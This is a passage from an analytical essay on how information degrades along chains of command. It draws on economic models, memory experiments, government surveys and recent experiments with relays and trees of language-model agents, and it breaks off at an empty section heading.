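X(L) − X(L+1) = (b − 1) × X(L+1) + μ(L).

The last term is a new random error. Moving X(L+1) to the other side gives X(L) = b × X(L+1) + μ(L). If b is 1, each level passes on what it received plus an error, and the errors accumulate. Marris and Mueller wrote that b could be less than 1 with effective monitoring, and their model implied that organizations could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn object that this would make a copy more faithful to the original than the original is, which no amount of monitoring can achieve.

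The objection holds if an order contains only X and nobody has any other information. If b is 0.6, an order to cut spending by $100,000 becomes an order to cut $60,000, then $36,000, and after six links less than $5,000. The errors stay small only because the message shrinks with them. By the data processing inequality, scaling a message down can't recover lost information.

It fails if X measures how far the message has strayed from the original and the person passing the message on has another source. After the first link, everyone is copying a copy, but a copy can be closer to the original than the version it came from. If the site manager types 28 instead of 22, the regional manager can correct the number by checking the laboratory sheet. This requires an independent look at the record or the work; reading the site manager's report more closely is not enough.

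A manager's own look at the work doesn't have to be accurate to help. In the earlier example of progress figures, suppose each link in a single chain adds an error with a spread of 5 points and a slant of 2 points. Each manager above the bottom also visits the work and forms an impression that is unbiased but has a spread of 10 points. She moves the figure she received 40 percent of the way toward her impression before passing it on.

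| Links | Spread without visits | Spread with visits | Bias without visits | Bias with visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 12.2 | 8.0 | 12 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 15.0 | 8.0 | 18 | 4.9 |

The visits make b equal to 0.6, because 60 percent of the inherited error survives each link. The bias never exceeds 5 points, however long the chain. So Marris and Mueller were right that monitoring can stop errors from accumulating, although some error always remains. But the 5-point limit holds only if the visits don't share the slant. If site crews tidy up beforehand and every visitor comes away 5 points too optimistic, the bias approaches 10 points.

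An independent view of the work helps only if the supervisor passes it on. Datta (1996), in *On Control Losses in Hierarchies*, surveyed models of supervision and found that collusion between supervisors and subordinates keeps the firm's size finite.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also call it illogical that errors in Marris and Mueller's model rise in proportion to the length of the chain, because an error can spoil only information that is still correct. Their objection holds for a list of facts that are each either correct or wrong, but if each link adds a bias of 2 points, the total bias does grow in proportion to the number of links.

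### A spiral and what would stop it

In van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's own simulation, control collapsed in eight of ten runs. This spiral depended both on the exponent of 1.2 applied to the quality of the superior's questions and on how little she learned without asking.

Besides the answers to her questions, she receives routine data, such as cash flows, and whatever the subordinate volunteers. In the program printed with the article, these extras restore 0.3 percentage points of the information she needs in each cycle of question and answer. Without any garbling, a superior who has 99 percent of that information would fall to 98.8 and recover to 99.1. One who has 90 percent would fall to 88.1 and recover only to 88.4, so her next question would be worse. The tipping point is about 98.5 percent. Random garbling eventually pushes her below it, and she would then keep sinking even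 if every later message arrived perfectly. With the linear relation, a poor question would do no extra harm, and the 0.3 points would usually be enough to bring her back.

The article states its equations twice. One version raises the garbling, rather than the question, to the power of 1.2, which would leave the relation linear and prevent the spiral. The printed program raises the question to that power.

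The extras matter as much as the exponent. A poor question can lower the superior's information by at most 6.7 points in one cycle, which happens when she has about 40 percent of what she needs. If the extras restored 7 points each time, she would recover from any level as long as messages arrived intact. With 9 points she would recover even if every message were as garbled as the program allows. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn accept that other sources can postpone the collapse, and mention the works councils (bodies of elected employees) that Unilever's Dutch branch cultivated partly for the information they supplied. In their equations, a large enough supply from such sources prevents the collapse, although they expect these sources to leave the pattern of their results unchanged.

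They also describe a United Nations soil survey that one of them came across in Sierra Leone in the 1980s. The local government had not supplied the vehicles it had promised, and after a few months of desk work the foreign experts had nothing useful to do. Two or three years later they were still there. The UN monitored spending strictly, and the project's accounts were probably in order, but nobody at the top knew that it was producing nothing. Someone along the chain had evidently decided not to tell a superior. Accountants can trace spending through records without asking the experts about their work, but there was no comparable way to check on the maps.

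## What studies of people and organizations have found

How much control a long chain loses depends on how much each link loses and whether anyone restores it. Psychologists since Bartlett have studied the losses by having strangers retell things to one another. Organizational researchers have usually relied on indirect measures, such as what officials know about the places they serve or whether companies with more layers earn less. They have rarely compared the message that left the bottom with the version that reached the top.

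### Retelling from memory

In work published in 1920 and 1932, Bartlett studied serial reproduction, in which each person reproduces the previous person's version of a passage or drawing from memory. Williamson quoted Bartlett's conclusion that names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, and that people also turned descriptions into their opposites, moved events around and reversed conclusions. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reprint Williamson's account of one example, in which eighteen people redrew an owl in turn. Each worked from the previous sketch, and the last person drew a recognizable cat.

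The head of the construction company most needs the names and numbers, in this case the east foundation and 22 megapascals. The drawing of an owl that became a cat also shows that errors can be hard to spot at the end of a chain. A viewer might have questioned a smudged owl but would have had no reason to question a neat drawing of a cat.

The errors probably take a sensible form because people fill gaps in their memory with what they expect. *How memory biases affect information transmission* contains a formal analysis of serial reproduction along these lines. Suppose that everyone in the company is used to cores that break at about 34 megapascals, and that each person who recalls a figure unconsciously moves it a quarter of the way toward 34. If the weakest core breaks at 22, the reported figure becomes 25 after one link, 27 after two, 29 after three and just over 30 after four, which meets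 the design strength. With enough links, the figure would settle near 34 whatever the foundation was like. A manager's visit to the site also shifts an inherited figure, but toward the condition of the actual work.

Passing a message to a new person does more damage than having the same person repeat it. In *Bartlett revisited* (2014), Roediger and colleagues compared people who recalled the same list of words several times with chains of people who passed a list along. Each list was built around a missing word that people often remember seeing, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired" without "sleep". Those who recalled the list repeatedly kept as many of the real words at the end as at the beginning. In the chains, the number of real words fell markedly with each link, but the false word turned up about as often as before, so it made up a growing share of what remained. If a chain started with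 ten real words and one false one, and each link lost a fifth of the real words, the false word's share would rise from 9 percent to 20 percent after four links. This supports economists' practice of counting links rather than the number of times someone repeats a report.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also quote Roediger and colleagues, who wrote that virtually every earlier experiment they could find using Bartlett's method showed more error in longer chains. This establishes that error increases with chain length but gives no rate for Williamson's formula.

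Some parts of a message survive retelling well. In *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game*, researchers passed 21 versions of three short stories along chains of three people recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The retellers preserved how surprising each story was with high accuracy, even independently of its facts. If company reports worked this way, the chief executive would learn that something alarming had happened but might be wrong about what it was or where. In the construction company the alarm disappeared first, because each manager had limited space and perhaps a reason to sound calm that the retellers did not have.

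Unexpected details can survive one or two retellings before they are lost. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes an experiment in which people passed along a story with some details that fitted gender stereotypes and others that contradicted them. People reproduced the contradicting details in the first two retellings, and the story drifted toward the stereotype later in the chain. A company that compared reports between only two adjacent levels could miss this kind of loss.

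### How far the laboratory resembles an office

Bartlett's findings are a weak basis for assuming the same large loss at every link. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, argue that psychologists wrongly credit him with the view that memory always distorts. He did make some sweeping claims in challenging the idea that remembering is mostly accurate, and Williamson chose one of the more sweeping passages.

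Bartlett's choice of material also affected his results. His best-known story, "The War of the Ghosts", is a Native American tale that his English participants found strange. In a later experiment, people passed on the urban legend of the vanishing hitchhiker more accurately over five reproductions than they did Bartlett's story, although they still made mistakes. They also recalled more when they expected a strict audience than a lenient one. Fidelity probably varies a good deal from link to link within one company, since two engineers who discuss concrete every week are closer to the people who retold the familiar legend, while a head office that hears about frost damage once in ten years is closer to Bartlett's participants.

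Managers can also keep the report in front of them while they write the next one. The site manager who typed 28 instead of 22 made a copying error, which is rarer than forgetting. Chains of language-model agents resemble the office here, since each agent works from a text rather than from memory. But the volunteers in these experiments had no boss to please, no promotion to win and usually only one message to handle. Memory experiments therefore overstate some of the losses in an office and omit the ones that Downs considered most important.

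### Measuring results and watching work

One study tried to measure control loss in working organizations using 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments. The researchers distinguished output control, in which a superior measures what people produce, such as sales or the number of foundations completed, from behavior control, in which a superior watches how they work. Output control passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss, but behavior control showed almost no consistency from one level to the next.

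No single value of Williamson's a could describe both results. The researchers concluded that behavior control depends on local conditions and should not be expected to pass from level to level, so they did not treat the second result as a failure. A foreman on a frosty site has good reason to watch the crew closely as it pours concrete, while a regional manager has little reason to watch experienced site managers that way. Supervision would differ greatly between the two levels, but the company would have lost nothing.

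Large companies seem to rely on forms of control that hold up across many layers, such as output measures. Among 78 companies that ran department stores, the larger ones used output measures more. This was partly because they had more layers, and partly because of how they divided work among departments and how similar the tasks within a department were.

Questionnaire answers show that the practice of measuring results passed down the hierarchy, but not that the results reported back up were accurate. A chief executive who asks for monthly progress figures can expect every site to produce them, even if some round their figures up.

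### What Ethiopian officials know about their districts

A survey of the Ethiopian government gives a better view of what reaches each layer. *Hierarchy and Information* (Rogger and Somani, 2018) reports on face-to-face interviews in 2016 with 1,831 officials in 382 federal, regional and district organizations. The interviewers asked for basic figures about the districts the officials served, such as the population or the number of children in primary school, and the officials had to answer from what they already knew. Rogger and Somani compared the answers with the census and the government's own statistics.

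Officials had no answer to 23 percent of the questions they were asked. Of those who gave a figure for a district's population, about one in five came within 20 percent of the census, and nearly half were off by 50 percent or more. Across all the questions about citizens, 49 percent of officials were off by at least 50 percent, though Rogger and Somani (2023) report a share of over 50 percent in the journal version. The share was 62 percent on questions in officials' own field, such as questions about schools for education officials. Only 18 percent of federal and regional officials correctly ranked a small, a medium and a large district of their region by population, about the same as the 17 percent expected from guessing. If these officials allocated money according to their beliefs about population, a district would get at least 30 percent too much about a quarter of the time.

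If errors accumulated at each link, officials would know less the higher they sat. The survey allows three comparisons.

| Step up the hierarchy | Change in the size of errors |
|---|---|
| From staff to their manager in the same office | None that Rogger and Somani could detect |
| From district offices to regional and federal ones | Larger by a third of a standard deviation |
| From regional offices to federal ones | Almost none |

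A gap of a third of a standard deviation is noticeable but moderate. District officials were also 17 percentage points less likely to say they didn't know. Knowledge was therefore lower after one of the three steps up the hierarchy, but not after the other two.

Breadth may explain part of that pattern. District officials answered questions about one district, while federal officials answered questions about three, in the region they had chosen as most familiar. This is Williamson's exchange of depth for breadth, and it would occur even if every report arrived intact. Rogger and Somani prefer an explanation based on authority. The central government can't overrule a district's day-to-day decisions, so district officials gain from being well informed, whereas subordinates whose managers may overrule them have less reason to find things out. They found that remoteness from the district, schooling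 and length of service explained little. In the organizations that monitored performance least, district officials knew no more than central ones, and in those that monitored it most, the gap was twice the average. None of these comparisons came from an experiment, so other differences between the offices could account for them.

Much of what the officials knew had not come up the chain. Sixty-three percent named field visits among their three main sources, and only 13 percent relied mainly on a computerized information system. Among central officials, 4 percent named formal contact with lower tiers as their chief source. The official statistics had come up the chain, but the people at the end of it had not read or remembered them. Schools report their numbers, and officials check them at each tier before the ministry publishes the totals. The median official thought it would take a day to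 get such figures on request.

Rogger and Somani tested whether delivering the information again would help. A random selection of organizations received the figures in an ordinary government circular, usually about two weeks before the interviews. Copies for the districts went through the regional offices, so they passed through a layer of the hierarchy. Officials in the organizations that received the circular made errors 0.28 standard deviations smaller than those of other officials, which is close to the advantage of working in a district office. The estimate adjusts for the type of question, the region and the official, and without these adjustments the circular made no detectable difference. All of the improvement came from organizations with below-average management, presumably because the others had already informed themselves.

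Officials with more accurate knowledge received only slightly better annual appraisals. When an official's errors were one standard deviation larger, the appraisal was about 0.03 standard deviations lower, which is consistent with Tullock's account. The size of officials' errors also did not predict how well schools and clinics in their districts performed, which counts against the assumption that a badly informed hierarchy must deliver bad results. However, districts where officials admitted that they didn't know the figures did somewhat worse.

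In *Information Technology and Government Decentralization*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2021) tried to measure the value of information that stays with middle managers. In Paraguay, the leaders of a ministry introduced a technology for monitoring agricultural extension workers, who advise farmers. The workers' supervisors knew things about them that the ministry did not. According to Rogger and Somani, this local knowledge led to better choices about where to direct the monitoring. The knowledge stayed with the supervisors rather than being distorted on its way up, and a ministry could use it without receiving it by letting supervisors decide whom to monitor.

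### Counting layers in Washington

Paul Light, who studies public administration at New York University, has spent decades counting the layers at the top of the United States government. In *People on People on People*, Light (2017) used federal directories to list every title in the five senior ranks of the cabinet departments, from secretary to administrator. One was "associate principal deputy assistant secretary". Brookings' *Federal bloat is at a 60-year high* extends the count to 2020.

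| Year | Different titles | People who held them |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 17 | 451 |
| 1992 | 33 | 2,409 |
| 1998 | 51 | 2,385 |
| 2004 | 64 | 2,592 |
| 2010 | 61 | 3,123 |
| 2016 | 71 | 3,265 |
| 2020 | 83 | 4,886 |

Brookings cautions that the directory had moved online by 2020 and may have had room for more names, which would inflate the last figure for people but not the one for titles. No order passes through 83 officials, because the list combines titles from all the departments. In 2016 the tallest department, Defense, used 37 of them and the shortest, Housing and Urban Development, used 15. The earlier Brookings article gave Kennedy four layers of senior appointees and Light gives him seventeen, so the count depends heavily on the definition of a layer. Adding posts at an existing rank widens that rank without lengthening the chain. For example, the Center for Presidential Transition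 (2024) reports that the State Department has added five assistant secretaries since 1992.

Light also traced some chains of command down to front-line workers. In 2002, nurses in veterans' hospitals reported upward through nine formal layers, and air traffic controllers through twelve. When he included gatekeepers such as chiefs of staff, both groups had nineteen layers above them. This is more than the formula for the number of links in a hierarchy would predict, since nine links with a span of 10 would be enough for a billion workers. In a department with a million employees, nine links would mean fewer than five subordinates for each superior, and nineteen would mean about two.

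Many of these posts seem to exist for reasons other than supervision. Light describes how titles spread as departments copy one another. Only one cabinet secretary had a chief of staff in 1981, but by 2016 all of them did. Departments have also used promotions to get around pay freezes. Layers in Washington have therefore accumulated partly because a title is a cheap reward, whereas economists from Coase to Williamson explain the depth of a hierarchy by the amount of work managers have to coordinate.

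Attempts to flatten the hierarchy have had little lasting effect. The number of titles fell by three between 2004 and 2010 and then rose by ten. Light credits Vice President Al Gore with reducing the number of layers in the 1990s, but Light's own count of layers rose from 33 to 51 between 1992 and 1998, although the number of people fell by 24. Any reduction in layers must have been made and reversed between the two counts. Light also warns against leaving posts vacant without eliminating them. When Donald Trump took office in 2017, he said he would leave many senior posts empty because they were unnecessary. Light expected the vacancies to leave the president knowing less about his own departments, because the procedures that carried orders down and information up still ran through those posts.

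Light and Brookings both assume that layers distort information, and neither measures how much any layer lost. Brookings says that in 2020 eighteen layers separated the top of the health department from the protective equipment in the national stockpile that hospital staff were waiting for, and compares the result to a game of telephone. But an empty stockpile would have left hospitals short even if the secretary had run it personally. If each of the nineteen links above a nurse lost 10 percent, only 14 percent of what Washington intended would reach the ward. Even that might not harm patients much, because nurses learn most of what they do from their training and from the doctors beside them.

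### Whether deep companies do worse

Canbäck tested Williamson's later account of the limits of firm size on 784 publicly traded American manufacturers with sales above $500 million, using 1998 as the reference year. He jointly estimated how several features of a company affected its growth and profitability. The results supported most of Williamson's explanations. Companies with insulated managements, which Canbäck identified from the firm's age and its officers' tenure, grew more slowly. Companies with weak incentives had lower profits. Economies of scale, however, favored large firms.

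The explanation closest to control loss was the only one Canbäck could not confirm. He measured distorted communication by the number of hierarchical levels, which he could find for 386 of the firms. Firms with more levels were slightly less profitable but grew slightly faster, and each difference was about as large as its margin of statistical error. He reported the result as inconclusive, with a p-value of 21 percent, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five.

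This is weak evidence against Williamson. The number of levels is a poor measure of distortion, because two companies with seven levels may lose very different amounts of information at each. In Williamson's model, a company also chooses its number of levels according to how accurately it passes information between them, so the deepest companies should lose the least at each level. A comparison of deep and shallow companies could therefore show no penalty for depth even if every company lost information at every level. To detect the losses, a researcher would need companies that had added or removed levels for reasons unrelated to how well they communicated.

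The size of real companies is more informative, but it is hard to interpret without knowing their fidelity. In the basic model, the construction company's best size was about 30,000 workers, with a span of 10 and a fidelity of 90 percent. Many real companies are far larger, but raising the fidelity to 92.3 percent would raise the best size to a million workers. A giant company is therefore evidence against the model only if someone can show that its fidelity is below that level.

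A company's size can imply a minimum level of fidelity, however. A company at both of the limits that Canbäck reported, a million workers and ten levels, would have a span of about 4.6, so it would need many more managers than a company with a span of 10. With the construction company's wages and prices, it would break even only if 76 percent of the work followed the plan. To achieve that, each of its nine links would have to preserve at least 97 percent. None of the laboratory chains or questionnaires measures loss precisely enough to distinguish a link that preserves 97 percent from one that preserves 90.

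## What experiments with chains of language-model agents have found

An experimenter can run the same chain of language-model agents many times and change only what each writer reads, which isn't possible with human managers because they can't forget a report and write it again. Early work copied Bartlett's method. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) mentions a 2024 study by Perez and colleagues in which language models played the telephone game with a text, and the text drifted toward versions that the chain tended to settle on. Liu gave agents a task that required them to find things out and act on what they were told, which the telephone game does not.

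### Eight agents and a 300-character note

Liu built 56 small computer games with hidden rules. An agent reads a text screen, types up to five short actions and reads the result, repeating this until it reaches the goal, runs out of moves or breaks a rule that ends the game. Each attempt, called a life, earns zero to five marks depending on how far the agent gets. In one game the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the agent has to work out how they function. Two of the lamps show the settings the dials need. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, and the game ends if the agent doesn't complete the operation correctly within three moves.

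Each game has sixteen starting positions with the same rules, so a successor can't simply copy a predecessor's moves. The rules of each game come down to five to eight facts, which Liu stated in a note of at most 300 characters. The model that Liu used to check the games reached the goal in 0.6 percent of lives without the note and in 96 percent with it. An agent that fails therefore lacks knowledge that fits in 300 characters.

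The experiment compares one agent that plays eight lives and keeps its whole history with a relay of eight agents (seven links) that play one life each. Each agent receives a note of at most 300 characters from its predecessor, plays, and writes the next note from that note and what it saw. The table gives average marks over the last four lives, and the marks of agents that played a single life with either no information or Liu's own note.

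| Model | No information | Relay | Whole history | Liu's note | Share of learning lost in the relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% |
| gpt-6-luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash (31 games) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% |

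The last column divides the relay's shortfall by the single agent's gain from experience. With gpt-6.1-sol, the single agent gained 2.45 marks and the relay fell 0.64 short, or 26 percent. The relay fell short with all six models. By the eighth life, most relays scored about as well as the single agent had after four.

Liu modeled the experiment on one from 2021, in which Tessler and colleagues had chains of eight people pass messages about unfamiliar video games. Those chains learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. But each person in a chain had two lives and could pass on a route as well as a rule, so the two results don't show that people are better than language-model agents at handing over work.

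### One summary and a summary of summaries

A relay differs from a single agent in three ways. A new agent takes over each time, the account of the past has to fit into 300 characters, and the writer of each note has seen only one life and the previous note. To separate the effects of these differences, Liu ran two more chains. In one, each new agent received the complete record of all earlier lives instead of a note. In the other, each agent still played from a 300-character note, but the writer of that note could read the complete record.

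For each of three models, Liu ran all the chains on the ten games where that model had lost the most in the relay. The table splits the loss, in marks, into its three parts.

| Source of the loss | gpt-6-astra | gpt-6.1-sol | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new agent each life | −0.49 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| Compressing the record once | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Compressing a compression | 1.08 | 1.82 | 0.81 |
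| Total | 1.31 | 2.59 | 2.03 |

Liu detected no loss from changing the agent, and fresh copies of gpt-6-astra did slightly better than the agent that had played the games. For the two stronger models, most of the loss came from writing notes based on earlier notes. When the writer could read the record, notes of the same length recovered 82 percent of the total loss for gpt-6-astra and 70 percent for gpt-6.1-sol. For gpt-5.6-terra they recovered only 40 percent, and the loss from a single compression was slightly larger than the loss from repeated compression.

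Picking the ten worst games probably makes the remedy look more effective than it is. Liu ran only three relays per game for these models, so some games will have been picked because their relays were unlucky, and new runs of those games would have scored better even without the remedy. But the remedy also helped across all 56 games, where gpt-6.1-sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks it had lost, or 61 percent.

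Longer notes helped too. On its ten worst games, gpt-6.1-sol scored 1.65 in the ordinary relay with 300-character notes, 3.83 with 1,500 characters, and no higher with 3,000. With 300-character notes written from the record, it scored 3.47. Changing the instructions had almost no effect. Liu's instruction to revise the inherited note raised the score to 1.98, and an instruction to keep a ledger of what had been confirmed, ruled out and left open lowered it to 1.57.

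Liu's explanation is that an agent can pass on only what it has already worked out. Suppose the engineer who logs the frosty night leaves the construction company before the laboratory has tested any cores, and doesn't mention the frost in the handover note because it seems unimportant. Both engineers are honest and competent and have enough time, but the next one receives three weak results without knowing about the frost that caused them. An engineer who could read the old pouring log would quickly find the cause. Downs's officials omit what they judge unimportant or unwelcome, whereas here the importance of a detail becomes clear only after the person who knew it has left.

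The pattern of losses across games fits this account. The relay lost 0.03 marks in the 13 games that a single gpt-6.1-sol agent solved within two lives, 0.62 in those that took three or four, and 1.01 in those that took longer or that the agent never solved. For gpt-6-astra the figures were 0.09, 0.65 and 0.56. Weaker models lost most on games that were easy for the strongest, and lost little on the hardest games because they had learned little there to pass on. A better model therefore moves the loss to harder problems but does not eliminate it.

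### What each link keeps and what it adds

Williamson's formula requires a fidelity for each link, and Liu's data give a rough estimate of it. Another language model read each note and answered a multiple-choice question about every fact in the game, with "the note does not say" among the options. When one note stated a fact correctly, the next note also did so 89 percent of the time for gpt-6.1-sol and 87 percent for gpt-6-astra. These rates are close to the 90 percent assumed for the construction company.

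If nothing else happened along the chain, seven links at 89 percent would preserve 44 percent of the facts in the first note. The first notes of gpt-6.1-sol contained 30 percent of a game's facts, so the eighth would contain about 13 percent. The notes in fact improved, to 50 percent by the fifth life, and then stayed there. Every agent also played a life of its own, and a fact missing from one note turned up in the next 14 percent of the time. With 11 percent of the known facts dropping out at each link and 14 percent of the missing ones coming in, the share should settle near

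0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11) = 56%,

a little above what Liu observed. Losses occur at every link, as Williamson assumed, but they don't multiply down to nothing, because each agent's own life does the work of a manager's visit to the site.

Only about 6 percent of the facts stated in late notes from gpt-6.1-sol were false, but these errors were hard to remove. The next writer repeated a false statement 60 percent of the time and corrected it 16 percent of the time. Liu averages these rates over the whole chain, so they don't show whether the sixth link keeps as much as the first.

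A manager in the middle of a company usually has no life of their own to play and only reads reports and writes another. The 14 percent that came from direct experience would be much smaller, and the losses might multiply after all, but Liu did not test a chain in which some agents only read and wrote. The experiment also leaves out other features of a hierarchy. Each agent has one predecessor and one successor, so nobody combines ten notes into one. The agents take turns at the same job, so nobody reports to a superior who gives orders. No agent gains from a note that makes its own life look successful, so the experiment measures omission and copying errors but not deliberate slanting.

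Liu also doesn't claim that losses this large would occur in software engineering or other real work. The games are small and artificial, the models come from only two companies, and Liu has not published the code.

### What the software removes before anyone reads it

Liu's remedy depends on a complete record, and agents do not always receive one. A program called a harness runs an agent's tools and decides which results to show the model. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, examined a harness whose agent searched recordings of a Linux computer's activity for the cause of a fault. Over 720 runs the tools returned 11,189 results, and the harness cut off 3,827 of them at a fixed length. It did not do this for lack of room, since the longest text the model received in any run filled less than 6 percent of what it could accept.

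The harness always cut off the end of a result, so in the calls that Sehgal and colleagues checked, one list of data reached the model 99.3 percent of the time and another list in the same results reached it 4.7 percent of the time. A single fidelity figure therefore can't describe that link. A second agent with the same harness would lose the same list, so the cut acts as a shared bias, although nobody had an interest in hiding anything.

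To measure the effect of the cut, Sehgal and colleagues repaired the harness and then reintroduced only this defect. The agent named the faulty process in 14 of 15 runs with the repaired harness and in all 15 with the defect, but the defect raised the median number of tool calls from 53 to 68. When they also reversed the order of the data, so that the cut removed the list containing the culprit, the agent still succeeded every time but needed 76 calls. The culprit in these recordings was the busiest process on the machine, and the agent could find it in other ways, so the loss added work without changing the answer. Liu reports a similar result from KC and Budathoki's study of interrupted programming tasks, in which handover material reduced the successor's work more than it raised the success rate.

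The cause of a failure should be harder to identify when only one piece of evidence points to it. Sehgal and colleagues tested such a case with data from a real system, where the cut deleted all 128 entries in the relevant list. The agent identified the right service in three of six runs with the repaired harness and in none of five with the defect. This result is only suggestive, because all three successes would fall on the repaired side about one time in eight even if the cut made no difference. The weak concrete in the construction company is a similar case, because only the laboratory sheets would reveal it until the columns were up.

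In one run with 554 worker agents, 98 sent nothing to the agent that wrote the conclusion. Reporting was voluntary, and that agent could not tell whether a silent worker had found nothing or had found something and not sent it.

### How much a tree of agents delivers

Hierarchies branch, and the closest work on branching combines measurements with a model. He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, asks how many of the facts that agents discover at the bottom of a tree reach the agent at the top. An agent that receives b items keeps each of them with probability

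r(b) = C × b^(−δ),

where C is the chance of keeping an item that arrives alone and δ measures how quickly crowding lowers that chance. From recordings of research agents at work, He estimates C at 0.571 and δ at 0.34.

Suppose there are 100 findings. An agent that reads them all keeps each one with a probability of about 12 percent, so 12 survive. Now suppose that ten agents read ten findings each and report to an eleventh. Each agent now handles only ten items and keeps 26 percent of them, which is much better. But every finding has to pass through two such summaries, and 26 percent of 26 percent is less than 7 percent, so about seven survive. The benefit of narrower attention exactly offsets the second round of crowding, and what remains is one extra factor of C. In general, a tree with k links between the findings and the top delivers

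C^k × N^(1−δ)

of N findings. The exponent on C works just as the exponent on a does in Williamson's formula, and the size of the task affects every arrangement equally.

The calculation also includes a loss in the orders passed down the chain. In a set of 1,012 annotated runs of multi-agent systems, about one instruction in sixteen led to work that missed the instruction's aim. With this loss included, each added link keeps 53.6 percent of what would otherwise arrive, so three links deliver 29 percent of what one link would, and four deliver 15 percent.

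The conclusion that deeper trees always lose more information depends on the shape of r(b). If agents kept everything up to some number of items and dropped some only beyond it, a tree in which no agent received more than that number would lose nothing, while one agent reading all the findings would lose a great deal. He accepts this and advises giving each agent as many items as it can summarize almost without loss. If instead every agent passes on one item however many it receives, every tree delivers exactly one finding. Adding layers then makes no difference, as happened when Downs's added layers each condensed less.

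The figure of 0.571 is also a doubtful measure of what happens to a subordinate's report. Liu counted a search result as kept if the agent's next message named it or used distinctive words from its title, so an agent that rightly ignored a useless result counts as having lost it. This explains some of the gap between 57 percent and the 87 to 89 percent that he found for facts an agent had chosen to write down. He measured C at a single step, from a search to the next message, and assumed that it stays the same at higher levels, where each item would be another agent's whole report. He calls this assumption an idealization.

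Depth has advantages in He's account that are unrelated to delivering more findings. Mistakes in a subordinate agent's memory disappear when that agent finishes, while mistakes that reach the top agent stay, so it helps if the top agent reads little. Long memories are also expensive to reread. For the same money, a tree with two links delivers more than a single agent once there are about 400 findings. The best depth in He's account is two or three links for ordinary tasks and only nine for a task with ten million billion findings.

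In practice, agents seldom form hierarchies. The main agent delegated work to another agent in 7.8 percent of 7,244 sessions with two commercial programming agents, Claude Code and Codex, and no subordinate agent delegated further. The sessions therefore provide no evidence of how information degrades in a deep chain of agents.

### One agent or several on the same budget

Teams of agents often outperform a single agent because they use more computation, which makes it hard to see what they lose by communicating. Tran and Kiela gave teams and single agents the same budget of reasoning tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Four models answered questions that require several facts in sequence. In the chain, a planner divided the question into steps, workers took the steps in order and passed messages forward, and a final agent wrote the answer.

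With 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 41.8 percent of questions correctly on average and the chain 37.9 percent. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 42.6 percent and the chain 38.7 percent. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, the chain did better, scoring 36.4 percent to the single agent's 29.0 percent.

For one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, little of this gap seems to come from messages that dropped a known answer. On 124 questions, the single agent was right and the chain was wrong. In 23 of these, the chain had written the correct answer somewhere in its reasoning but left it out at the end. In the other 101, it never wrote the answer down. The chain's workers tended to wander across more topics, while the single agent's reasoning stayed closer to the wording of the question. An instruction that loses its purpose on the way down would have a similar effect, so handoffs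 between agents may have caused more than those 23 failures.

Tran and Kiela also replaced part of the agents' source text with random tokens. The single agent still did better when 30 percent was replaced, but the chain was clearly better at 70 percent. Dividing the work helps when one reader can no longer tell the relevant material from the rest, which is the exception that the data processing inequality allows. Questions with short answers differ from reports to a superior, however, because every agent in the chain works toward the same answer and the final agent has nothing else to decide.

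Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of practical tasks, with the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did 81 percent better than a single agent. In the construction company, ten agents could price repairs at ten sites, but they would probably do badly if each wrote a tenth of one building's schedule.

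An added layer can reduce errors, as one study of teams of language-model agents found. When agents worked separately and their results were combined unchecked, errors grew by a factor of 17.2. When a coordinator checked each agent's work, the factor was 4.4, so this extra layer removed more errors than it introduced. The comparison gives little evidence about the effect of chain length, because none of the teams was a chain that grew by one link at a time. The study's statistical model also explains only 37 percent of the variation in performance.

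### Chains that seem to get better

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, report that errors shrink along a chain. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. They split each answer into separate claims and scored how far the claims lacked support, from 0 to 1. In the chains of three, this score fell from 0.42 at the first agent to 0.27 at the last, but the share of facts that were correct also fell, from 78.9 to 76.9 percent.

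Unlike players in the telephone game, every agent in this chain read the original question and all the earlier answers, so no information could disappear just because the previous agent had left it out. The improvement therefore doesn't contradict Liu's finding about notes written from notes.

Any improvement may not be due to the chain either. Three models took part, and their averages show that they always worked in the same order. Llama 3's average over all its answers, 0.272413, is identical to the average for the last position in the chains of three, and GPT-5.3's average equals that of all the first agents. Llama may have made fewer unsupported claims than the others, and might have scored 0.27 even if it had gone first. Separating the two explanations would require running the models in a different order.

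Jamshidi and colleagues also tracked what happened to individual claims from one agent to the next. Agents corrected or weakened 54.6 percent of them and made 7.3 percent worse, while 15.2 percent disappeared or were needlessly corrected. Some of the apparent gain in reliability therefore came from saying less, and counting only false statements would miss the lost information.

### A decay curve without an experiment

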